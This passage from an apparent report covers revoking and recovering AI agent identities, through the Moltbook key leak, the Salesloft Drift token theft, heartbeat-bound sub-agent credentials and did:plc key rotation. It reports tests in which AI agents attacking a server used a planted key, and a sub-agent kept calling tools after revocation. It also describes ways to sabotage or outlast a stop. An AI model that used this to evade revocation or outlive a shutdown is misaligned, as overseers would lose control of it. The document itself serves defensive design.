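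Getting the agent back doesn't repair its record, because buyer-7's profile would still show whatever a thief had posted. Wiz says the open database puts all the posts, votes and reputation scores from that period in doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that impersonation on this scale makes it unclear who is behind an account. The bicycle maker could compare its own logs with the profile and delete the posts that buyer-7 hadn't made, but other agents may already have acted on them.

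### One store and one reset

The reset is a strong argument for central authority. If Moltbook had been unable to replace the keys itself, it would have had to ask 17,000 owners to do so. Even if 80% had responded within a week, a very good rate for a security notice, a thief could still have used the other 3,400 owners' agents. The reset protected every owner's agents at once, including those of owners who never heard about the leak.

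The same central position made the leak possible, since one missing set of rules exposed every agent. A platform that can rescue every agent does put them all at some risk, but it can reduce that risk. To reset a key, it has to be able to change the record of which key it accepts, but it doesn't need to store the key in readable form. Moltbook could have stored a hash of each key, a value that is easy to compute from the key but infeasible to reverse. When an agent presented a key, the server would compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. Someone who copied the database would then have got 1.5 million hashes but no usable keys, and Moltbook could still have reset every key.

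Hashes don't protect against an intruder or employee who can change the database, because that person can replace buyer-7's stored hash with the hash of a key they hold. The best a platform can do is make this difficult and visible, for example by requiring two employees to approve each reset and notifying the owner when one happens.

### When Meta bought the platform

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price and was hiring its founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr. Moltbook then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents. Their names, posts and reputations were records in its database, so Meta gained control of them when it bought the company. Meta also gained control of the instruction file that the agents fetch every 30 minutes, so owners who had trusted Schlicht with all this now had to trust Meta or leave.

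Moltbook's terms changed within days. The January version made agents responsible for their posts and asked owners to monitor them, which made little sense because an agent can't pay damages. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* describes new terms that make the human user solely responsible for an agent's actions and omissions. Digital Today reports that the new terms also give agents no legal rights and require users to be at least 13.

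A post on X in mid-March reported that Moltbook had cancelled every key again and would issue new ones only to owners who accepted these terms and proved that they were human. If the report is right, the same power to reset keys that had protected owners from thieves in February gave Meta a way to get their agreement, because owners who refused would lose their agent's name and history.

The new rule is clearer about who answers for an agent, but it places all the responsibility on someone who only partly controls it. If another leak let a thief post as buyer-7, the bicycle maker would have to argue that its agent didn't make the posts, and most of the evidence would be in Meta's logs.

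### Bans, refusals and closure

Moltbook can also stop an agent deliberately. To keep out spam, it makes most agents solve a garbled arithmetic puzzle before a post appears, and it automatically suspends any agent that fails ten in a row. A faulty software update could get buyer-7 suspended. Moltbook's instructions for agents explain the automatic suspension but don't mention a way to appeal. In the early days, Schlicht left most moderation to an AI agent named Clawd Clawderberg. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which relays an interview with NBC News, quotes Schlicht as saying that the bot removed spam and banned users on its own.

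Hashgraph Online, which runs a separate registry of agents, uses a Moltbook claim to help check who controls an agent. If Moltbook gives an agent to the wrong person, a registry like this may repeat the mistake. An owner whose agent is banned from Moltbook may also find it harder to prove control elsewhere.

If Moltbook refuses to restore buyer-7, the bicycle maker can complain but can't overrule the decision. It still has the agent itself, since the model, the memory files and the supplier permissions don't depend on Moltbook. It could register a new name, probably with a different X account, but it would lose the old name, along with its followers and reputation score. Some identifier systems let a holder move a name to another host without the first host's consent, but a Moltbook name exists only on Moltbook. If the site closed, every agent's name there would disappear.

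The bicycle maker has to take any useful precautions before the dispute. It can state on its own website which Moltbook account belongs to buyer-7, so that it can later point people to a replacement. It can save copies of the agent's posts while the key still works. It can also make sure that nothing valuable, such as a supplier's agreement to wait thirty days for payment, depends on the Moltbook account.

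## The Drift token theft: how quickly an agent can be suspended

Moltbook could cancel every agent's key because it had issued all of them. But an agent that works for businesses often holds credentials from several companies, in which case no single company can stop it everywhere. One example is Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on company websites. Salesloft, which sells Drift, held the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep records of sales and support requests. In August 2025, a thief used those tokens to copy data from companies around the world.

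### What happened and when

The thief began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, which they could get into from March to June. They then entered the cloud servers behind Drift and took the tokens, according to findings by the security firm Mandiant that appear in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Notices from the companies and a report by Google's investigators, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), give the rest of the timeline:

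- 8 August: The thief began exporting data from customers' Salesforce accounts and continued until at least 18 August.
- 9 August: The thief used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to get into a very small number of email accounts on Google Workspace.
- 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- 26 August: Google's investigators published their warning.
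- 28 August: Salesforce disabled Drift's connection to its service at 04:09 UTC, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), and announced at 19:16 that it had cut off all of Salesloft's other products too. Google confirmed the misuse of Drift Email, revoked the tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.
- 5 September: Salesloft took Drift offline.
- 7 September: Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products, but not Drift.
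- 16 September: Salesloft brought Drift back online.

It is unclear how many companies lost data. A Google analyst said that more than 700 organizations were "potentially impacted", and Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* repeats that figure. By early September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. The true number is probably well above 22, because companies have little reason to volunteer that they were affected.

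In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice didn't mention the stolen tokens. Salesloft also told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they weren't affected, which turned out to be wrong. The software company Elastic received no notification that it was affected, but it searched its own systems and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

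The request to reconnect was risky. Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who followed the instructions on 20 August may have given new tokens to a system that the thief could still enter. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing misuse, but it hired Mandiant only about a week after asking customers to reconnect. It would have been safer to leave Drift disconnected until someone knew how the thief had got in.

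### Who could stop what

| Who | What they could stop | When they did |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Drift itself, and the tokens it managed for customers | Salesforce tokens on 20 August, all of Drift on 5 September |
| Salesforce | Any app's access to Salesforce, for every customer | Drift's tokens on 20 August, its connection on 28 August |
| Google | Drift Email's access to Google Workspace | 28 August |
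| Each customer | Drift's access to its own accounts, and the API keys it had given Drift | Varied, with Cloudflare disabling Drift's account on 25 August |

Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it asked the customers to do so at each service.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed record of its own case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and studying how the company's support system worked. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in under three and a half minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens three days after the copying, and Cloudflare heard about the theft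 three days after that. Salesloft, Salesforce and Cloudflare could each have stopped the thief in the four and a half days between the first login and the copying, but none did.

Okta, a Drift customer that sells login systems, had already set its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from certain internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits this limit with blocking the thief, who tried to use a stolen token from another address. The limit also let Drift keep working. Few companies set such limits because, as CyberScoop explains, someone has to get the addresses from every vendor and enter them by hand.

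Thieves have since tried the same method elsewhere. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a theft of tokens from another business application, Gainsight, that began in late October 2025. In June 2026, Salesforce (2026) disabled the connection of a third app, Klue Battlecards. Customers seem to depend more and more on Salesforce to disconnect apps in an emergency, even though they choose the apps themselves.

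### Global revocation and local blocks

A global revocation cancels a credential at its issuer, so every relying party that checks with the issuer refuses it. A local block is one relying party's refusal to deal with the agent. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation for an agent registry, assigns these powers to different people. An agent's owner or the registry's administrator can revoke the agent globally. The registry then adds the agent to a signed list, which each relying party's gateway downloads every 300 seconds by default. Someone who runs a gateway can block the agent there immediately, but can't revoke it for anyone else.

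Suppose buyer-7 starts sending strange orders to 30 suppliers. If one supplier blocks it, the other 29 keep accepting its orders. If the bicycle maker revokes buyer-7 globally, all 30 will refuse its orders, but this may take another five minutes, and the saddles it has already ordered will still arrive. Clawdentity recommends using both: the supplier blocks first, and the owner revokes afterwards. This seems right, since the supplier is often the first to see the problem, and a mistaken block cuts the bicycle maker's agent off from only one supplier.

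Each gateway also needs a rule for when it can't download a recent list. If it keeps accepting agents (fails open), a thief can keep using a revoked agent by cutting the gateway's link to the registry. If it refuses them all (fails closed), a fault at the registry stops every agent. A supplier of bicycle parts could reasonably fail open for small orders and closed for large ones.

A global revocation cancels only the credentials that one issuer controls. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for every Salesforce customer on 20 August, but the tokens for Google Workspace stayed valid for another eight days. To stop an agent everywhere, its operator needs a list of all its credentials and who can cancel each one. The bicycle maker should draw up this list when it sets up buyer-7, because compiling it during a theft would give the thief more time.

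### Detection and decision

Detection was the slowest step in the Drift case. Salesloft told customers on 20 August that it had detected the problem that day, 12 days after the first misuse, while Salesforce says its own security teams noticed unusual activity. The Drift Email misuse went undetected for 19 days.

A canary credential, a fake key that defenders leave where an intruder will find it, can shorten this delay because no legitimate agent has a reason to use it. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested such keys against a group of AI agents that were attacking a server. Three agents used the key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and the server revoked each agent's access on first use. It then refused 58 further requests from them. Other agents kept their access because each had its own identity.

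Canaries might have helped against the Drift thief, who searched the stolen data for passwords and keys. If a company had put a fake key in its support records, it would have got an alarm when the thief tried the key. By then the thief would have copied that company's data, but Salesforce could have warned other companies.

After detection, someone has to decide to stop the agent, and stopping it can be disruptive. Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August but left its connection available for another eight days, so customers could reconnect. When Salesloft took Drift offline, its customers lost the chat agent on their websites for 11 days. A company that expects such disruption will want more evidence before it acts. Automatic rules, as in *Optional Traps*, avoid this delay, but they also remove the person who might notice that the alarm is false.

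### Delivery and cached tokens

The decision then has to reach every system that accepts the agent's credential. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay, which hardly matters for a human user, allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls by agents making 100 a second.

A message can also arrive without having any effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

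- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
- C1: The issuer's system puts a message in its sending queue.
- C2: The receiving system acknowledges the message.
- C3: The receiving system checks and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway that might accept the agent installs the block and confirms this.
- C5: No forbidden action takes effect at any of those gateways during a set period of observation.

They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 show progress, but the issuer would see the same C0 to C3 records whether or not the gateways were enforcing the block.

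To test this, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways that control access to files and a database. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared successful to the sender, but the four gateways kept accepting the revoked credential. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls took effect after the revocation, and a second full run gave the same count. Those 112 were all the calls sent to the cut-off gateways, so the proportion only reflects how the researchers had divided the calls between gateways.

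They also tested an AI agent that could choose its next step after each reply. With delivery working, the gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the revocation. With the link cut, it made 344 calls, and 145 changes to files or the database took effect. The bicycle maker can run a similar test without special software. After disabling buyer-7, an employee can send a harmless request with its old credential to each important supplier and confirm that all of them refuse it.

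Tokens that a server accepts without checking their status also delay suspension. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second and someone revokes its access just after it has received a new token. If the token is valid for 60 minutes, the agent can take up to 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 further actions. A token valid for five minutes allows 10 × 300 = 3,000, as does a gateway that downloads Clawdentity's list every 300 seconds. The operator also has to cancel the refresh token, or the agent will get a new access token. With five-minute tokens, however, the agent has to renew its token 12 times an hour, and a failure of the authorization server would stop it within five minutes.

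### Sub-agents and the heartbeat bound

Buyer-7 might start 50 sub-agents to collect quotes, each with a credential of its own. If the bicycle maker shuts down buyer-7, the sub-agents can continue until their credentials expire. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls them zombie agents and proposes a way to stop them without sending each one a message:

1. Every few seconds, the parent agent's software signs a short message containing the time, called a heartbeat, and sends it to the sub-agents.
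2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the two together.
3. The service receiving the request checks both signatures with stored public keys and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents' credentials soon become useless. Deochake proves this limit on the delay:

*Wz* ≤ *Wmax* + *Δh* + *ε*

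- *Wz*, the zombie window, is the longest time after the parent's revocation during which a sub-agent can still prove its identity.
- *Wmax* is the maximum age of heartbeat that services accept.
- *Δh* is the time between heartbeats.
- *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and a service's clock.

The formula includes *Δh* because services count a heartbeat's age in whole intervals. If the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the maximum age is 30 seconds, a service accepts a heartbeat three intervals old and rejects it when the fourth interval begins. That can be up to 40 seconds after the parent sent it, or 41 if the clocks may differ by one second. At ten actions a second, a 41-second limit allows about 410 actions instead of 36,000.

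The longest delay Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. In another test, five AI workers kept calling tools after Deochake shut down their parent agent. With ordinary hour-long tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Shutting down the top agent in a hierarchy of 49 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. One result exceeded its limit. A sub-agent's sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds instead of 8, perhaps because of clock or processing delays.

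The method doesn't depend on the sub-agents' cooperation. Deochake told one to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It obeyed, but once the heartbeats had expired, all ten of its attempts failed. Under a defence that relied on the agent following safety instructions, it made 20 successful calls after being revoked.

Heartbeats could also have made the Drift tokens less useful to the thief. A copied token worked from the thief's own computer for days. If each request had needed a fresh heartbeat, the thief would have had to keep collecting them from Drift's servers, which may have been possible given how long the intrusion lasted. A thief who steals the parent's signing key can make new heartbeats until services receive a message telling them to reject it, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

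The limit also excludes the time before anyone decides to stop the parent. Deochake gives total exposure as detection time plus *Wz*. If an agent misbehaves for 12 days before anyone notices, replacing hour-long tokens with heartbeats reduces the total from about 289 hours to 288. A company with Drift's problem would gain far more from better monitoring.

### Jobs already in the queue

Jobs that an agent has already scheduled can still run after all its credentials have stopped working. Suppose buyer-7 schedules an order in a supplier's system on Sunday afternoon, for release at 6 a.m. on Monday. The bicycle maker revokes the agent that night. The supplier's system checked the credential when it accepted the job and may not check it again, in which case the order goes through.

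*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a stricter definition of completion that covers such jobs. A revocation is complete when every system where the agent's work could take effect has blocked the old authority, and the records account for all the work those systems accepted before the block. No later action may rely on that authority. The definition covers sub-agents, queued messages, timers, reservations and messages in transit between companies. It doesn't require anyone to undo orders that a supplier accepted before the block.

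Cancelling an agent's task through the standard protocols may not stop all its work. Zhu and Wang note that a cancellation under MCP, which connects agents to tools, or A2A, which connects agents to each other, is a request to stop. An acknowledgement of that request doesn't prove that all the work has stopped.

Shared work makes this harder. Suppose a freight-booking agent works for both buyer-7 and the sales department. Stopping it would delay the sales department's deliveries, but leaving it running would let it continue buyer-7's bookings. In Zhu and Wang's design, each job therefore records whose authority it uses. After buyer-7's authority is revoked, a job may continue only if a new check finds that it has sufficient authority from elsewhere and the job itself stays unchanged. Otherwise, someone could keep buyer-7's orders going by relabelling them as sales work.

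Their system reports that the revocation is complete, that it is incomplete, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. If a supplier doesn't reply, the system treats that as missing evidence, however long the bicycle maker waits. This may frustrate administrators, but it is more accurate than reporting success after a timeout.

Zhu and Wang tested a software version on 17 cases, all of which gave the expected result. When the software only cancelled the task or only retired the old authority, scheduled work still took effect. Blocking the old authority where the work would take effect stopped it, even after a restart. A separate checking program accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 altered ones. The tests used no outside providers, so they show that the software follows the definition, but not that real providers would supply the necessary evidence. If a provider's system cannot block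 or list queued jobs, the answer could stay at "not enough evidence" forever.

### When the stop is the attack

Fast suspension is also useful to a saboteur. If a rival can get buyer-7 suspended on the morning of a tyre auction, the bicycle maker loses the auction even though nobody has stolen any keys.

A false alarm might be enough to get an agent suspended. In one *Optional Traps* test, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but fetched a debugging page, preferred the fake key it found there, and lost its access. A rival who knew of such a trap could email the fake key to buyer-7 and hope that buyer-7 tried it. An attacker could also exploit heartbeats, because services can't distinguish a stopped parent from a blocked connection, so blocking the heartbeats for 40 seconds can stop every sub-agent. Accidental losses are much less of a problem. In Deochake's simulation, random loss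 of 10% of heartbeats led services to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate attempts, and sending a few heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%.

Well-meant suspensions can also be too broad. When Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products on 28 August, investigators had found no evidence of malicious activity in the connections of any product except Drift. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) records that the others stayed disconnected until 7 September. Meanwhile, customers' sales records stopped syncing between the two systems, and Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile its data before restarting. Salesforce's caution was reasonable on the first day, since Google had just shown that Salesloft's account of the theft was too narrow. Ten days is a long time to suspend products on suspicion, though Mandiant needed time to check them.

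A mistaken stop does less damage when its scope is narrow. Separate credentials let an administrator suspend one agent without stopping the others, and separate permissions make it possible to block only some of that agent's actions. For example, an alarm could stop buyer-7 from placing orders but still let it read email and warn suppliers of a delay. Okta's address limit was even narrower, blocking only requests from addresses it didn't allow.

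Automatic expiry limits how long a mistaken suspension lasts. The bicycle maker could let any sponsor or automatic alarm suspend buyer-7's orders for four hours, after which they resume unless a second person extends the stop. A saboteur could trigger the alarm again, so a repeat within the same day should go straight to a person. If there are signs that a credential was stolen, the company should revoke it at once and end the suspension only after issuing a new one, so that expiry doesn't bring the stolen credential back into use.

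Someone who didn't order the stop should review it soon afterwards, whether the order came from an administrator, a platform or a court. The reviewer needs to know who ordered it, on what evidence, and what it interrupted. Salesforce could rely on Mandiant's findings when it reconnected Salesloft's other products, but a small operator can't hire outside investigators for every alert. For buyer-7, it would be enough for the head of purchasing to read the log the next morning and withdraw the power to suspend from anyone who keeps using it without good reason.

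## The did:plc identifier: ranked keys and 72 hours to undo a takeover

An owner who lost control of a Moltbook agent could regain it only if Moltbook cooperated. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, uses identifiers called did:plc, which their owners can recover without the platform's consent. DID stands for decentralized identifier, a web standard, and PLC for Public Ledger of Credentials, a public log of every change to these identifiers. According to the PLC Organization, an association that is preparing to run the log, over 40 million accounts have a did:plc identifier.

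Some of those accounts belong to AI agents. In *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, astral100 (2026) put the number of autonomous agents on the network at more than 40. The astral100 account itself belongs to an agent, Astral, operated by a person called JJ. Forty is few compared with the numbers in companies' directories, but these agents deal mostly with strangers, who can't look them up in an employer's records.

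### A name computed from the first record

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets many companies host accounts on one network. The host is the platform whose server stores an account's posts and other data. Suppose the bicycle maker wants a did:plc identifier for buyer-7. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The company's software writes a first record with the keys that will control the identifier, buyer-7's public handle and the address of its host.
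2. It signs the record with one of those keys.
3. It computes a hash of the signed record, using a standard function called SHA-256.
4. It writes the hash in letters and digits and keeps the first 24 characters.

The result looks like did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz. Each of the 24 characters after the prefix carries 5 bits, for a total of 120, so a forger would need about 2¹²⁰ attempts to find a different first record that gives the same name. Anyone can recompute the name from the first record. *Risks of DID:PLC* (Agent IO, 2026) does this for the author's own account and gets the right name.

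The name depends only on the first record, so it stays the same when the keys change. Each change is a new signed record, called an operation, which contains all the current information and the hash of the previous operation. A central server, the directory, checks the signature, timestamps the operation and publishes it in the log.

Creating an identifier is free and requires no proof of who is behind it. Agent IO found that over 17 million operations, a fifth of the log, created identifiers for a server that doesn't exist. A supplier can verify that an order comes from the same buyer-7 as last year's, but the identifier alone doesn't prove that buyer-7 works for the bicycle maker. The handle can help, because it can be an internet domain that the company owns, and the supplier can check that the domain and the identifier point to each other.

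### The 72-hour rule

An identifier has one to five rotation keys, listed in order of rank. Any one of them can change anything about the identifier, including the list itself. The signing key used for daily work isn't normally on the list, so it can't make these changes.

The ranks matter when two holders disagree. A cancelling operation succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- The directory receives it within 72 hours of the operation it cancels.
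- The key that signs it ranks above the key that signed the operation it cancels.

The cancelling operation includes the hash of the last operation its signer accepts as valid, and the directory discards everything after that point. The directory uses the key ranking from before the dispute, so if a thief with a lower-ranked key deletes the top key from the list, the holder of the deleted key can still undo the deletion for 72 hours.

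Suppose buyer-7's list has the bicycle maker's key first and the host's key second. The company keeps its key offline in a safe, and buyer-7's software has only the signing key. (On Bluesky, the host normally keeps the signing key too, and an agent posts by logging in to the host.) At 09:00 on Monday, a thief who has just stolen the host's key uses it to sign an operation that replaces both rotation keys and the signing key with the thief's own. The directory accepts the operation because the host's key was on the list. Suppliers who look up buyer-7 now find the thief's signing key and reject orders from the real agent. The bicycle maker has until 09:00 on Thursday to undo the change.

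If the company notices at 10:00 on Wednesday, 49 hours have passed. An employee takes the key out of the safe and signs an operation that follows on from the last one before the theft. The new operation restores buyer-7's signing key and leaves out the host's stolen key, which the thief could otherwise use again. The directory accepts it and cancels the thief's operation. The thief can't reverse this because the host's key ranks below the company's.

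If the company notices at 10:00 on Friday, it is 25 hours too late, and the directory rejects the cancelling operation. The company can't make an ordinary change either, because its key is no longer on the current list, so the thief keeps buyer-7's name permanently.

Now suppose the thief steals the company's key instead and uses it at 09:00 on Monday to remove every other key. No key ranks above it, so nobody can cancel the operation, even if the company notices within a minute.

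The company can still save the identifier if it discovers the burglary before the thief uses the key. It needs a second copy of the key, kept somewhere else, to sign an operation that replaces the key. The thief can't cancel that operation, because a key can only cancel operations signed by a lower-ranked key. If the host signed the replacement instead, the thief could cancel it for the next 72 hours, because the stolen key outranks the host's.

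A lost key is easier to recover from than a stolen one. If a fire destroys the company's only copy of its top key, the host can sign an operation that installs a new one. This seems a good way to share the power of recovery, because the host can act at once to prevent a lockout, but the company can overrule the host with its higher-ranked key.

A company can improve on this by ranking a key in a bank vault first, one in the office safe second and the host's key third. If a burglar took over the identity with the office key, the company could use the vault key to undo the takeover within 72 hours. But did:plc doesn't require two keys to agree, so any one key on the list is enough for a takeover if nobody responds in time. An operator that wants several people to agree would have to split a key between them, as Shamir proposed.

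### Using the 72 hours

The specification doesn't require the directory to notify anyone of a change, so the operator has to watch for it. Suppose a thief uses the host's key at 18:00 on the Thursday before Easter. The window closes at 18:00 on Sunday, but the bicycle maker's staff don't return until Tuesday. Since the log is public and the directory streams new operations as it accepts them, the company could run a small program that phones two employees whenever buyer-7's entry changes. It would also need someone who can reach the safe on a holiday.

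The thief's change takes effect at once, whereas some cryptocurrency wallets make a new key wait before it gains control. Even if the company acts on Wednesday, the thief has had 49 hours to place orders as buyer-7, and cancelling the key change doesn't cancel the orders. Suppliers can limit the damage by checking the log before they accept a large order. If buyer-7's keys have changed in the past 72 hours, they can phone the bicycle maker or wait. This would also delay honest orders after routine key changes, but those changes might happen only once or twice a year.

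PLC Directory mentions that owners may one day be able to choose the length of the window. A small business might want two weeks, but its suppliers would then have to wait that long to be sure a key change was final.

The 72-hour rule also covers permanent deactivation, which anyone holding a rotation key can carry out. The specification has no suspended state, so pausing buyer-7's identifier also requires a rotation key, and that key is a lot of power to give someone whose only job is to stop the agent.

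### The host usually holds the only key

Most operators don't have the protection in this example. By default, the host holds the only rotation key, according to AT Protocol's guide to recovery keys. Without a rotation key, an operator can't undo what the host does or what a thief does with the host's key.

The PLC Organization (2026) explains the default by pointing out that people find keys hard to look after, and that an owner whose host has the keys can get back in with a password reset by email. AT Protocol's guide tells most users that they don't need a key of their own. That advice is sensible for a personal social media account, but the operator of an agent that can spend $20,000 does need one.

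Bluesky's hosting adds a further risk because the company seems to use the same two rotation keys of its own for all new accounts. When Agent IO examined the log of about 85 million operations in March 2026, those two keys appeared far more often than any others. Someone who stole them could point each of those accounts at a different host, set a new password there and log in to any other service that accepts AT Protocol logins. A stolen Entra blueprint credential has a similar effect on one vendor's customers, but these keys cover most of a social network. If the thief had only the lower-ranked key, Bluesky could use the other to undo the changes, but it would have to do so for millions of accounts within 72 hours. Agent IO recommends giving each account its own rotation key.

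An operator can register a key in three steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair with a free tool called goat and stores the private key offline.
2. The operator logs in with the account's password and requests a code, which the host sends by email.
3. The operator submits the code and the new public key, and the identifier's list then has that key in first place.

The operator can then overrule the host's changes, or move the account to a new host if the old one closes or refuses to cooperate. Moving also requires backups, because the identifier doesn't contain the account's posts or images. AT Protocol's guide recommends exporting them periodically.

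Registering a key early also protects against a thief who has the account's password and can read the operator's email. That thief could go through the same three steps and put their own key first. The operator could cancel the addition within 72 hours if the operator's key was already first, but nobody could cancel it if the host's key was the only one. The host could sign a new operation to remove the thief's key, but the thief would then have 72 hours to cancel the removal.

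### What the directory can and cannot do

The directory has no rotation keys, so it can't forge a change to buyer-7's identifier. But according to PLC Directory, it could still deny service by rejecting valid operations or withholding information, or publish the wrong version of events when two operations conflict.

Either would be most damaging during a theft. If the directory refused the bicycle maker's cancelling operation until 09:00 on Thursday, the thief would keep the identifier. The directory also records the timestamps that everyone uses to calculate the 72 hours, and Agent IO regards these as the real source of the directory's authority. A dishonest directory could ignore the deadline and let someone with an old rotation key take an identifier back years later. Bluesky's keys therefore remain a small risk to an account even after its owner has moved it to another host and removed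 them.

AT Protocol's guide suggests that users without their own key may be able to recover an account by working with the directory during the 72 hours. The specification has no procedure for this, and the directory can't sign on anyone's behalf, so an operator shouldn't rely on such a recovery.

Copies of the log are the main protection against a dishonest directory operator, because they would show that the operator had altered or dropped an operation. Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* reports that the company released software in February for keeping a live copy. It also says that Bluesky removed some invalid test operations from the directory in October 2025 to make it match the written rules. The removal was presumably harmless, but it shows that whoever runs the log can delete entries. Copies help less if Bluesky closes public access to the directory. The microcosm project,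 which builds tools for the network, warns that logins would then fail and posts would become impossible to fetch.

Bluesky has run the directory from the start, and it also holds the rotation keys for the accounts it hosts. This is dangerous because one company could sign a change to an account and also decide whether to accept the owner's objection. Bluesky announced in *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025) that it would support an independent body to run the directory. According to astral100's *ATmosphereConf 2026* (2026), Daniel Holmgren, who works on the protocol at Bluesky, described the purpose at a conference in March 2026 as "threat modeling against evil Bluesky PBC".

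That body, the PLC Organization, announced on 28 September 2026 that it formally existed as a Swiss association, a legal form without owners or shareholders. Its next major step is to take over the directory, and Bluesky remains in charge until then. One of the association's five board members is a Bluesky engineer, and another has a small investment in the company. Bluesky paid for the initial work, though the association intends to find other funders.

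The association still has to write its first policies for the directory, including how to handle an operator who has convincing proof of a theft but discovers it after the 72-hour deadline. Making an exception would help that operator, but it would turn the directory into an override authority, and thieves would start submitting convincing evidence for false claims. It would be better to keep the deadline strict and offer owners automatic alerts when their keys change.

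### KERI commits to the next key in advance

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) is another system for identifiers that stay the same when their keys change. It has no central directory. Services called witnesses keep copies of each identifier's log, and anyone can check the log's signatures.

Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0005*, a commentary on KERI's design, describes a problem with separate rotation keys. Every use gives a thief another chance to capture the key, so a careful designer adds a higher-ranked key to replace it, then one above that, and so on. KERI avoids this by using each rotation key for only one rotation:

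1. The operator creates two key pairs, one current and one next. The identifier's first log entry contains the current public key and a hash of the next one.
2. The agent's software signs its daily work with the current private key. The operator can keep the next private key offline.
3. To rotate, the operator publishes the next public key and signs the change with its private key. Anyone can check that the public key matches the earlier hash.
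4. The same log entry contains the hash of a new next key, ready for the following rotation.

Suppose a thief copies the current key from buyer-7's server. The thief can place orders but can't rotate the keys, because that requires a key that matches the published hash. The bicycle maker can lock the thief out by rotating the keys at any time, even three months later, but the thief can keep placing orders until then.

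A thief who gets the next private key before the company uses it can rotate first and take the identifier. KID0005 describes this loss as irreversible. The thief would have to steal the key from storage or when it is first used, because the hash hides even the matching public key until then.

A thief might also get a key that the company has already replaced and use it to forge an old log entry. This would deceive only suppliers who can't get a copy of the original entry. In the table, the operator's key ranks first for the did:plc identifier and the host's key ranks second.

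| Stolen key | Can a did:plc operator keep the identifier? | Can a KERI operator keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The key for daily signing | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time |
| The host's rotation key | Yes, within 72 hours of the takeover | KERI doesn't need one |
| The operator's top key (did:plc) or next key (KERI) | Only by replacing it before the thief uses it | Only by rotating before the thief does |
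| A key replaced long ago | Yes, if the directory enforces the deadline | Yes, if suppliers can see the original log |

Neither KERI nor did:plc sets a deadline for dealing with a stolen signing key, provided the did:plc operator keeps that key off the rotation list. They differ more in how they handle a lost key. With did:plc, the host can replace an operator's missing key, but a KERI operator who loses the only next key can never rotate again. A KERI operator can instead require, for example, any two of three next keys, and so keep control of the identity if one is lost or stolen.

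Trust over IP's *KERI specification* also provides for cooperative delegation, in which the controller of one identifier creates another beneath it. The bicycle maker could create buyer-7's identifier this way. A change to buyer-7's keys would then take effect only after the company recorded its approval in its own log. A thief with buyer-7's next key would still need that approval, so the company could keep an identifier it would otherwise lose.

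Delegation requires the senior party to consent before a change takes effect, while did:plc lets it object afterwards. If the only person who can approve changes can't be reached, a delegated agent has to wait for a new key, but a did:plc host can install one immediately. If nobody is watching, the delegated agent is safer, because a thief's change can't take effect without the company's approval. The bicycle maker's orders can wait a day, so delegation would suit buyer-7 well.

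### Leaving a host

In 2026, NIST asked for comments on its concept paper about agent identity, which covered companies' own agents and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A March submission under Astral's name asked NIST to include agents on open networks and support identities that can move between hosts. It argued that portability prevents lock-in, preserves an agent's identity if its host closes, and supports a "right to exit" for both people's and agents' accounts.

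An operator with a top-ranked did:plc key and recent backups can move an agent's name and history to another host. Owners who objected to Moltbook's new terms had no such option. Astral's submission also calls for an agent's memories to move with it, but acknowledges that agents on Bluesky's network keep these privately, outside the protocol. The operator would have to copy the memories separately.

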